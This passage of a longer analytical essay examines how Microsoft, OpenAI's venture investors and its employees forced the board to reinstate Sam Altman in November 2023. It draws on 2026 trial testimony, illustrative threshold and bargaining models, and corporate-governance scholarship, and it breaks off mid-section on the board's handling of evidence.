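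Nadella said in his deposition that hiring them "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. At the trial he said he had not wanted Altman and Brockman to start their own company or recruiters to hire away the staff. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

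Nadella was right to worry about recruiters. The Irish Times reported that by Monday Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, was offering to match the salaries of OpenAI's researchers, and Mustafa Suleyman of the AI start-up Inflection was inviting people to join him. Microsoft's offer was therefore partly defensive. It also helped Altman because, as Toner later testified, it made the employees' threat to leave more credible.

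### Nadella's complaint about the board

When Musk's lawyers asked Nadella why he had supported Altman, he said that the directors "never gave me a specific answer" when he asked why they had fired Altman. He called the affair "amateur city". The Financial Times reported that he agreed that a lack of candour, the reason the board had announced, would be grounds to fire a chief executive. But he objected that nobody had shown him that the charge was true. He suspected that "jealousies" or poor communication were behind the firing, but gave no evidence.

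Nadella also thought that a director should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and partner. The directors had reportedly chosen not to tell him because they feared he would warn Altman. Given how quickly he came to Altman's aid, they were probably right. But their secrecy also hurt them, because on Friday the investor whose support they most needed knew no more about their reasons than the public did.

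Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, agreed with part of this criticism. He testified that the process "seemed rushed", that the directors had little experience of such matters and that they had received poor legal advice.

Still, the lack of an explanation can't be the whole reason for what Microsoft did. Its lawyers had the subsidiary ready by Saturday evening, little more than a day after Nadella first asked for an explanation. If Microsoft had mainly been waiting for the board's reasons, it would probably have waited longer.

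### Microsoft's advice on new directors

By Tuesday 21 November, Altman was discussing possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Smith in a group text. The messages first became public as an exhibit with most of the names redacted. GeekWire published the names in May 2026, after Musk's lawyers questioned Nadella about the messages.

Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive and venture capitalist, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's connections to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella testified that he had objected to both because of their ties to competitors.

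The Microsoft executives also suggested their own candidates for the board, mostly people who had run or helped to run large companies. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had led Xerox. Scott offered to quit Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, though he added he was "not really serious". When asked why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough maturity "to make sure OpenAI doesn't blow up".

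After Nadella's testimony, Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that Nadella had personally vetted and approved the nonprofit's new directors. According to GeekWire, Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. He answered "None" when a lawyer asked what Microsoft could have done if it had.

Toberoff exaggerated, judging by who got the seats. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people and that OpenAI initially chose none of them, though one, Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board in March 2024. Smith argued against Lawrence Summers, calling him "so mercurial" that choosing him would be "too risky". Altman said he would accept Summers anyway and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked only whether he could call Summers that night, and Summers got a seat. Neither of the two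 candidates Nadella opposed got one, but they might not have been chosen anyway.

It was still an odd way to choose a board, because the new directors were going to supervise Altman and investigate his conduct, and he was asking the company's largest investor whether they were acceptable. Taylor testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed their successors. That is legally correct, and they also took part in the negotiations, but Microsoft got to comment on the candidates before the list was final.

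Nadella has said that Microsoft did not want a seat on the board. A week after the crisis, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, relayed reports that no investor, including Microsoft, would get one. But Microsoft pushed for an observer, who can attend meetings without voting, and got one. It gave up the position in July 2024, saying that it had seen "significant progress" and no longer needed it, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

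### Thrive and the other venture firms

OpenAI's other investors had much less to bargain with. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) named Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and a16z. Most of them had bought in that April through a $300 million tender offer that valued OpenAI at $29 billion. At the November sale's $86 billion valuation, their stakes had nearly tripled on paper in seven months.

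Microsoft and the other investors began to press for Altman's return almost at once. By Saturday evening, Fortune (2023) had reported a "pressure campaign from angry OpenAI investors". On Sunday, Mollman (2023) wrote in *OpenAI investors are pushing for Sam Altman's return* that the campaign could also change the board. Investors reportedly drew up a list of possible directors that included Bret Taylor.

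Thrive led the effort and was the only one of these firms with strong leverage of its own. It had not yet paid for the employees' units and reportedly would not unless Altman came back. This may not have been a deliberate threat. Thrive had agreed on a price for a company with Altman in charge and its staff in place, and any buyer would have reconsidered when both were about to leave. Because the money was going to employees, Thrive's withdrawal would have cost OpenAI no cash, but it would have cost the staff, who were already angry with the board, their payout.

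Less is publicly known about what the other investors did. On Monday, the day after the board appointed Shear, Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest investors, called on him to quit. Sequoia and Tiger Global reportedly also worked for Altman's return.

Some investors also reportedly considered writing their stakes down to zero, that is, recording them as worthless in their own accounts. This would not have taken money out of OpenAI, but it would have shown very publicly that they had lost confidence, and it would have made it harder for the company to raise money from others.

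Microsoft's offer made things worse for the venture firms. If Altman and the staff moved to Microsoft, it would have them as well as its licence to OpenAI's technology, while the venture firms would hold stakes in a company with almost no staff. From Sunday night onwards, Microsoft could do reasonably well whether or not Altman returned to OpenAI, but the venture firms needed him back.

### The threat to sue

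By Monday some of the venture firms were talking to lawyers about suing the board. Someone at one of the funds said legal action "could come as soon as tomorrow" but did not say what form it would take, and Mathews's sources did not make clear what the firms would accuse the directors of. The board reached its agreement with Altman on Tuesday night, which removed the reason to sue.

A lawsuit by the investors against the board would have been difficult to win. Directors owe their legal duties to the organization they govern. In an ordinary start-up, that is a company in which the investors hold shares, but at OpenAI it was the charity. *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing*, by Tong, Hu and Godoy, quotes Minor Myers, a law professor at the University of Connecticut: "There is nobody exactly who ..."

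Even if a court had let the investors sue, they would have had to show that the directors had broken a duty, such as the duty to take care or to avoid self-dealing. Experts told Tong and colleagues that nonprofit boards have a lot of discretion under these duties, and the three outside directors held no equity in OpenAI, which made it harder to accuse them of enriching themselves. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska added that OpenAI ran its business through a limited liability company, which can narrow directors' duties to investors even further.

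Investors who held their stakes through Aestas had also accepted an agreement that put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit, which weakened any case against the board. Courts are reluctant to punish business decisions just because they turn out badly. Weitzel thought the investors would have a "weak case" and pointed out that Apple had fired Steve Jobs in the 1980s. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had more authority over the board than any investor. But their job was to protect the charity's public purpose, which did not obviously include investors' profits.

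Even a weak lawsuit can be expensive and unpleasant to defend, but a court case could take months or years, and the employees were threatening to leave within days. Myers thought the employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists did, because the nonprofit's control left the investors without their usual board seats or votes.

### What the investors were defending

Investors may have wanted Altman back because they valued him in particular, because they expected to lose money without him, or because they wanted a company whose decisions they could predict. These motives overlap a lot, but the investors' behaviour gives some idea of which mattered most.

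Some evidence suggests that Microsoft cared about Altman himself. On Monday Nadella said that he did not know who would be OpenAI's chief executive the next morning, but that he would keep backing Altman at OpenAI or at Microsoft. Smith's objection to Summers also sounds protective of Altman. He warned Altman, "Your future would be decided by Larry," although a board is supposed to decide a chief executive's future.

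However, Microsoft had been ready to work with someone other than Altman, and on Friday it publicly committed itself to Murati and her team. If Altman had joined Microsoft, he would have been an employee whom Nadella could fire. Nadella said of Altman's several business interests outside OpenAI, which included a cryptocurrency project, "We'll work through the governance aspects of it." Nadella was offering to supervise Altman, so it is difficult to see this as a defence of Altman against supervision in general.

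The financial motive is clearest for the venture firms, which had large paper gains and no alternative if OpenAI collapsed. Nadella also testified that he wanted to protect Microsoft's investment and "fight for it", in Piedmont Exedra's paraphrase. He could be relaxed in public about where Altman ended up because Microsoft stood to benefit financially either way. He objected to Greene and Gordon because of competition with Google and Amazon, not because of how strictly they might have treated Altman.

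At the trial, Nadella complained mostly about the board's unpredictability. He said it had given him no warning and no reasons, and that it lacked maturity. A jury would find these complaints more sympathetic than a wish for a $92 billion return, so they should be checked against evidence from 2023, which gives them some support. When Altman returned, Nadella welcomed the new board as a step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". OpenAI's customers were also nervous, and by Monday some had been in touch with rivals such as Anthropic and Cohere.

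Ibrahim Ajami of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, said the chaos showed why "it's very difficult to underwrite these companies today". Mubadala had a partnership with Microsoft but no stake in OpenAI to protect, so his remark is better evidence than Nadella's that investors disliked the upheaval itself.

A wish for predictability did not have to favour Altman, though. On Friday afternoon the least disruptive course would have been to let Murati do the job, and Microsoft said it would support that. But Scott wrote to colleagues that by that night a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign. Microsoft's lawyers had the subsidiary ready the next day. This order of events suggests that Microsoft was mostly following the staff, because it wanted to keep the people who made the technology and they wanted Altman.

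The same test does not work for the venture firms, because staff had begun to leave before most of the firms acted publicly. If the employees had accepted Murati as chief executive, Thrive and the other firms would have had to decide whether a stable OpenAI without Altman was still worth $86 billion.

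## Why did the board give way?

The directors kept their legal power throughout. On Tuesday 21 November, the three who had not signed the letter could still have refused to resign, kept Altman out and looked for yet another chief executive. They gave way because Microsoft's promise of jobs had made the employees' threat to leave believable, and because the nonprofit would have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it.

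A threat is credible if the people making it would have reason to carry it out when the other side ignores it. The credibility of the employees' letter therefore depended on what each of them would lose by leaving.

### One employee's choice

Business Insider described a four-year grant of profit participation units worth $2 million as typical at OpenAI. Suppose an employee is halfway through such a grant and half of it has vested. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose also that salaries are the same everywhere, and that the units keep their full value if OpenAI survives and become worthless if it does not. Finally, suppose that OpenAI's chance of survival falls by the same amount with each departure, from 90 per cent if nobody leaves to zero if all 770 employees do.

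An employee who leaves without another offer loses the unvested half of the grant but keeps the vested half, after signing the release. Microsoft offers to replace the whole grant. Its promise is only verbal, though, and the employee thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Microsoft will keep it. On average, the choices are then worth:

| | Nobody else leaves | 600 others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at OpenAI | $1.8 million | $0.4 million |
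| Leave without an offer | $0.9 million | $0.2 million |
| Leave for Microsoft | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |

Without an offer from Microsoft, staying is worth twice as much as leaving, however many colleagues go, so an employee who cared only about money would be bluffing if they threatened to resign. With the offer, staying is still better if everyone else stays, but leaving is much better if most of the others leave. Leaving becomes the better choice after about 170 departures, when OpenAI's chance of survival drops below the 70 per cent chance that Microsoft keeps its word. An employee who puts that chance at 85 per cent would leave after 43 departures, and one who puts it at 50 per cent would leave after 342.

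The offer mattered most to people who had joined within the past year. They had no vested units, so they would have lost their whole grant if they had left without an offer. This may partly explain why employees who had nothing to sell in December also signed.

Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion for hiring the staff is about $32 million per employee. A larger grant does not change the point at which the employee in the example would leave, because it raises the value of staying and of leaving by the same proportion. But a real employee with $32 million at stake might be more nervous about relying on a verbal promise.

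Individual holdings also varied greatly around the average. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reported from the 2026 trial that Brockman had around $30 billion of shares and Sutskever about $7 billion, when the company was worth $850 billion. If they had owned the same fractions at the 2023 valuation of $86 billion, they would have held about $3.7 billion between them. Everyone else would still have held nearly $28 million each on average, so either many other early employees must have had large stakes too, or Microsoft's estimate was too high.

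### From a few dozen names to more than 700

In the example, it makes sense to stay if everyone stays and to leave if nearly everyone leaves, so each employee has to guess what the others will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied situations like this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will act even if no one else has.

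Imagine ten employees, each with a threshold, which is the number of colleagues who must sign a letter before they will sign it too. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with a threshold of 0 signs unprompted, which prompts the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all ten have signed. Now suppose that the person with a threshold of 3 has a threshold of 4 instead. The letter stops at three signatures because nobody is willing to be the fourth.

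The two groups are almost identical, with average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6, yet an outsider would see a unanimous revolt in one and a failed petition in the other. In the group that stopped at three signatures, persuading one of the two people with a threshold of 4 to sign fourth would be enough to get all ten to sign.

At OpenAI, Brockman and three researchers resigned on Friday without waiting for others to join them, and dozens more employees announced on Sunday night that they were leaving. Microsoft's offer then lowered nearly everyone's threshold at once. In the worked example, the typical employee would never have left without the offer, but with it would leave once about 170 others had. Senior people signed the letter first, and junior colleagues probably gave each of those signatures extra weight. About 500 people had signed by the time most of the staff would normally have started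 work on Monday, enough to meet even the sceptic's threshold in the example.

The speed of the letter also fits a simpler explanation: most employees had made up their minds by Sunday night and would have signed regardless of what their colleagues did. The number of signatures is not enough to show which explanation is right. But the threshold model can explain how Sutskever might have been roughly right on Friday that the staff did not feel strongly, even though nearly all of them opposed the board by Monday.

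Employees also have a lower threshold for signing than for leaving, because signing carries little risk. Somebody might sign after 50 others have signed but resign only after 400 have resigned. The directors therefore could not tell from 745 signatures how many people would leave. If the dozens who had announced their resignations left and few others followed, OpenAI would be damaged but would survive. If enough of the trusting employees followed them, the number could pass the point at which the sceptics would leave too. The letter made this more likely, because every employee could see from it that almost all the others were at least prepared to threaten to leave.

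### The alternatives to Altman

A party's outside option in a negotiation is what it gets if it walks away. On Friday afternoon the directors had a good one, because Murati would run OpenAI and Microsoft had publicly said it would work with her.

The directors lost Mira Murati's support over the weekend. She was among the executives who gave them 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign. In her recorded testimony for the trial, she said she had backed Altman's return because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The directors had expected her to steady the company. When she was unwilling to remain interim chief executive, they began to consider more extreme options, according to a summary of the former directors' testimony in Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*.

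The executives' ultimatum alone did not make the board give way. The directors let the deadline pass and looked for other people to run OpenAI, which suggests they thought they could replace a management team, but they could not replace 700 employees.

### The merger talks with Anthropic

The most drastic option was a merger with Anthropic. Accounts differ on who suggested it. Sutskever said in his deposition that he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He remembered her telling the other directors about the proposal on a call that Saturday or Sunday. The directors then had a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever recalled Anthropic initially expressing "excitement".

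Marketing AI Institute reported that the deposition identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger, and that she quickly disputed this on social media. But in the transcript, Sutskever said only that Toner was, as he recalled, the director who supported the idea most. During the crisis, The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* reported that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic.

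In her deposition, played at the trial in May 2026, Toner called making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). According to Vocolife's summary, former directors called the merger "extremely risky". Even people who were open to it seem to have considered it mainly because their other choices were so poor.

Sutskever did not know what practical obstacles had ended the merger talks with Anthropic. Marketing AI Institute guessed that the obstacles were the two companies' agreements with their investors. That is plausible, since Microsoft could probably have vetoed a merger. The directors were about to lose OpenAI's managers and researchers, and a merger may have attracted them partly because Anthropic could have supplied replacements. But it would not have persuaded OpenAI's staff to stay, because it would have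 given anyone who wanted Altman back another reason to leave.

### Shear's two days

After the Anthropic talks, and after two candidates reportedly turned the job down, Emmett Shear was the directors' last alternative. He accepted on Sunday and said he would have someone investigate how the board came to remove Altman. According to The Decoder, he also denied that the board had acted because of a disagreement over safety. Many outsiders found that explanation the most natural, and Shear had no other to offer.

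According to a Business Insider account relayed by The Decoder, Sutskever had by then given staff two examples at an internal meeting. He said that Altman had given two people the same project, and had told two directors different things about one employee. The employees were not satisfied. These were very minor complaints compared with a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and Shear must have found it hard to defend the dismissal on that basis.

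Shear's threat to resign unless the board showed him evidence came at a bad time. Altman, Murati and Shear had each held the job of chief executive within three days, and nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. If Shear left too, the directors would have had to find a fourth chief executive. They had also chosen him themselves, so they could not easily dismiss his doubts as those of an Altman loyalist.

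### The board's choice after Microsoft's offer

When executives warned over the weekend that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner had answered that its destruction could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. Whether this justified holding out depended on what would happen to the work after the company collapsed. A charity with OpenAI's purpose might well accept the loss if dangerous research stopped, slowed down or moved to a more careful organization.

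Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made it much harder to argue for letting the company fail. The same people would have continued the same work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and whose directors answer to shareholders. The nonprofit would have had no say over that work. A director who believed that a charity should sometimes let its company fail could still conclude that doing so in this case would achieve nothing.

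Toner similarly testified that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, Luciano-Adams reported. She said the offer had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and given Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

Toner's account is the most direct evidence of why the board gave way, since she was one of the people who had to decide. It is not neutral, because a director who lost might prefer to say that Microsoft changed the situation than that she had misjudged her own company, and Musk's lawyers needed evidence against Microsoft. But her account fits the order of events. The directors refused to reinstate Altman on Sunday, Microsoft announced its offer that night, and two days later they agreed to take him back.

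Nadella gave the jury a different account of his purpose, saying he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees", who he feared would leave en masse. Whatever he intended, it is hard to see how offering them all jobs could have helped the board do that.

Talks that failed at the weekend could succeed on Tuesday because the board's alternative to bringing Altman back had become worse. To illustrate with rough scores, again invented, suppose that on Saturday a director rated OpenAI without Altman 8 out of 10, his return under an independent board 5, and his return with no conditions 2. The director would have refused both kinds of return. By Monday, doing without Altman meant losing the staff to Microsoft, which the same director might rate 1, so either kind of return was now better than refusing.

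Altman's position was strong, but there was a limit to what he could demand. At Microsoft he would have been Nadella's employee, and many of the people he led would not have wanted to work there. Suppose he rated going to Microsoft at 6 points, returning to OpenAI under an independent board at 7, and returning with no conditions at 10. He could threaten to go to Microsoft if the directors refused to take him back at all, but the threat was less credible if they refused only to give him a board seat, since he would still have preferred OpenAI. He also needed the directors' agreement, because nobody else could quickly give him back control of the company.

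### What each side got

Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but Altman gave up more than one might expect with 745 signatures behind him. He had reportedly insisted that every director who had supported his removal leave. On Sunday, according to press reports, he also wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing before he returned. Under the settlement, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board but D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman accepted an investigation, which was carried out by the law firm WilmerHale.

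Altman and Brockman did not get back the board seats they had lost on Friday. In early November, three of the six directors worked at OpenAI. The new board consisted of D'Angelo, who stayed on, and two new directors, Taylor and Summers. None of them worked at OpenAI, so the board was formally more independent of management than the one that had dismissed Altman.

So the directors got some of what they wanted in exchange for leaving. But the three-person board was interim, and most of the people who would supervise Altman in the long run had not yet joined. Its members also knew that most of the directors who had tried to remove him had lost their seats.

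### Would staff or investors alone have been enough?

The investors probably could not have forced the board to give way by themselves, at least not within five days. They had no vote on the board and a weak case in court. The only leverage that might have worked was Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing capacity. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) reports that Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. But a cutoff would have hurt Microsoft's own products, and Microsoft would have had little reason to consider one if the staff had been content.

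The staff came closer to being able to do it alone. Other companies were already trying to recruit them, so many researchers could have left without Microsoft's help, but they would have gone to different employers on different terms. If such offers were worth only 40 per cent of what the employee in the example already had, that employee would wait for about 430 colleagues to leave first, compared with 170 under Microsoft's offer. Scattered jobs would have appealed even less to employees who wanted to keep working together.

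Without Microsoft, the employees' threat to leave would have been less believable. It would also have been less frightening to a director who thought mainly about the mission. If the staff had scattered, one of the world's leading AI laboratories would have broken up, and its work would at least have been delayed. That would have made Toner's argument about the mission considerably stronger.

Before Microsoft made its offer, pressure from staff had not been enough. The board appointed Shear over the weekend even though the executives had threatened to quit and Brockman and three researchers had already resigned. But the mass letter came after Microsoft's offer, so nobody knows how the board would have reacted to 745 signatures alone. The staff were probably essential, and the offer probably made them strong enough to win quickly. Without the offer, the board could still have collapsed more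 slowly, over weeks of resignations.

### Can staff and funders override a board?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the crisis as an example of a general weakness in companies like OpenAI. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had used "amoral drift" to describe the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments over time. In their theory, the pressure comes through shareholders. A bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by doing something harmful. Small shareholders each know that their own decision will hardly affect the outcome, so even those who dislike the harm sell their shares. Directors who want to keep control therefore adopt the harmful policy before a bidder can.

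OpenAI was well protected against investor pressure. McCauley testified that she had understood it to be "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice. *Amoral Drift* argues that the danger came from a different group, which it calls "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who hold a large stake in future profits and also provide something the company can't do without. OpenAI's employees provided scarce skills, and Microsoft provided computing power. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but the employees and Microsoft could bring the company to a halt.

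The article suggests, as speculation, that the directors may have misjudged how powerful the staff and Microsoft were because they were so far removed from both. The later testimony gives this some support. Toner confirmed, as Field and Lopatto reported, that the board had taken no input from Microsoft or any other investors or customers before it acted, and Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly.

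The theory is less convincing about the role of equity. *Amoral Drift* emphasizes how much the employees stood to gain, with OpenAI's valuation rising from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of their units. (It puts the increase in the value of their equity at nearly 300 per cent, but those figures give 176.) This gave them a good reason to want Altman back, but equity also makes it expensive to leave, as the worked example shows, and their threat to leave became credible only when Microsoft offered to replace the equity. Employees who held no equity but could easily find other jobs could have made a similar threat, because the employees' power came from being hard to replace.

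The article considers two remedies. One is to link employees' equity to safety goals. The other is to pay employees in cash, which the company would raise by selling special bonds to investors who would accept lower returns if it kept to its mission. The article acknowledges difficulties, including measuring safety and finding enough investors to buy the bonds. Either remedy might change what employees want, but they could still leave together if they disagreed with the board, and those paid in cash would have less to lose by going.

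CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) described the employees' action as "informal unionization without the actual union" and suggested it might encourage staff elsewhere to defy unpopular board decisions. The comparison is helpful because it holds whether or not the employees wanted profit. Employees can use this kind of collective power to defend a chief executive, as they did at OpenAI, or to oppose one.

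Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) uses the crisis to argue that AI companies need such large investments that even creative governance structures will struggle to restrain the profit motive. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his view that good corporate governance could help for a while but could not replace government regulation of catastrophic risks in the long term. His argument does not depend on who forced the board to retreat, because a company that must keep raising billions has to satisfy its investors regardless of its bylaws.

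Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, replied that critics like these see only half the problem. They agree that directors who protect a mission may do too little and let profit win. But such directors may also do too much, because they answer to nobody and have no incentives that tie them to the mission. Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, on social questions. In 2021 those directors announced that they would stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions in market value, and then gave the licensee everything it needed to go on selling the ice cream there permanently. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.)

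Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board failed in the same way. In their view, it nearly wiped out the investors, and OpenAI may have become less safe because its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. The claim about investors is well supported, but the claim about safety is harder to establish because people leave companies for many reasons. Sutskever, one of the researchers they name, said in his deposition that he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

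The two criticisms are compatible. The board had the legal power to fire Sam Altman but not the practical power to carry the decision through. Fried and Reiter expect companies that install such directors to give investors an explicit right to remove them, like the one that a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders has over the trust that appoints some of its board. They acknowledge that this right would make the directors much less able to protect society. OpenAI's investors had no such right in 2023, so Microsoft and the employees had to threaten the company's existence to get most of the directors out.

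## Did staff and investors reject any check on Altman, or the way this one was carried out?

Employees and Microsoft forced most of the directors out, but their success does not show what they objected to. They may have been unwilling to accept Altman's removal for any reason, in which case better preparation would not have saved the board. Or they may have objected to a sudden dismissal that nobody explained. If so, a board that had stated its reasons, checked its evidence and secured a committed successor might have succeeded.

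The directors and their sources have since given much fuller accounts, in interviews and under oath. These accounts make it possible to compare what the board knew with what it said at the time, and to look for signs that people changed their minds once they heard the board's reasons.

### What the directors knew

In November 2023 the directors told the public only that Altman had not been candid with them. Staff also heard two minor examples from Sutskever. The directors had much more on file.

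Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been discussing his concerns with the three outside directors when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked if he had screenshots. In response, he wrote a 52-page memo alleging "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman, which may be why thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on The New Yorker's investigation of Altman in April 2026, counts seventy pages of messages about the two men.

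Many of the incidents sound petty. Techzine, citing the New Yorker article, lists allegations that Altman promised one job to two people, gave inconsistent accounts of who would take part in a livestream, and was untruthful about safety rules. The magazine's reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, called the material "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Toner similarly testified that the dismissal had "no one single cause", only the pattern, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). A pattern is harder to explain in a short announcement than a single scandal, which may be one reason the directors gave no examples.

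Some of the grounds were more serious because they affected the board's ability to supervise Altman at all. Several concerned safety reviews. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, he told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The New Yorker reported that McCauley found out when an employee took her aside as she left a board meeting.

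A related dispute arose over a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked if he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". A section of Sutskever's memo appears to cover the same incident.

The directors also complained of learning important things late or by accident. Toner testified that the board found out about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to the Daily Journal. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund whose profits would not go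 to OpenAI's investors.

They also discovered that Altman had once privately agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign as chief executive if both of them asked him to. The New Yorker reported that this alarmed the board, since Altman had in effect appointed a "shadow board" of his own. The agreement was a weak check on him, because by November 2023 Brockman was his closest ally and would never have asked him to resign.

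McCauley said in her deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." She also said, according to The Mendocino Voice, that the directors were hearing of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Outside directors get most of their information from the chief executive, so if they cannot rely on it, they can do little to oversee that person, whatever powers the bylaws give them.

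David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as a paid expert. He said that a board could not tolerate a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that the facts were true.

### Altman's answers

Altman denies being dishonest, and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lawyer began the cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said, "I believe so." When the lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

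Altman has said that he did not benefit from the startup fund, but that does not explain why the directors had not known he owned it. He also disputes the New Yorker's account of the private agreement with Brockman and Sutskever, saying he became chief executive only because he was asked. Brockman said that Altman had volunteered his promise in that agreement, and called it "purely altruistic".

After the dismissal, the directors pressed Altman on a call to admit a pattern of deception. People on the call told The New Yorker that he answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not remember saying this, but thezvi notes that he does not deny it. He replied to the New Yorker article in a blog post, according to AI Directory.

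Nearly every witness against Altman had some reason to be hostile. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he returned. Murati and Sutskever have founded their own AI companies. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) points out that Shivon Zilis, the former director who testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT, works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever, however, still owned a very large stake in OpenAI when he testified, so he stood to lose money if he harmed the company.

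The agreement between these witnesses is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the others' accounts are not independent of Murati's. She supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, and the memo helped to persuade the outside directors. Toner's discovery about the GPT-4 enhancements and McCauley's about the test in India do not seem to depend on Murati. Those two discoveries and the launch of ChatGPT, which the directors experienced for themselves, are therefore probably the best support for the board's case.

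### What the jury did not decide

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit does not show whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because the jurors were never asked that question. Musk's lawyers brought up the dismissal mainly to attack Altman's credibility. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, and Fortune (2026) reported that it did not rule on the merits of his complaint.

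The dates make the verdict even less useful here. According to the technology site devtake, the cut-off dates for the three claims were 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. The site is not an authoritative source, but the dates are plausible because the two in August fall exactly three and two years before Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024. The jury therefore considered what Musk knew or should have known well before the board removed Altman, and even before ChatGPT came out.

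The verdict was also only advisory. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, would make the final ruling, and she said in court that she agreed with the jury. The jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped in any wrongdoing. The trial's value as evidence about November 2023 lies in the sworn testimony, and the verdict does not vindicate Altman's conduct towards his board.

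### How the directors carried out the removal

Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". Reuters reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, so the rush must have come towards the end.

As a result, much of the evidence went unchecked. Sutskever's memo claimed that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he did not ask Lightcap about it. Murati also told Sutskever that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman, and he did not ask Brockman about that either.

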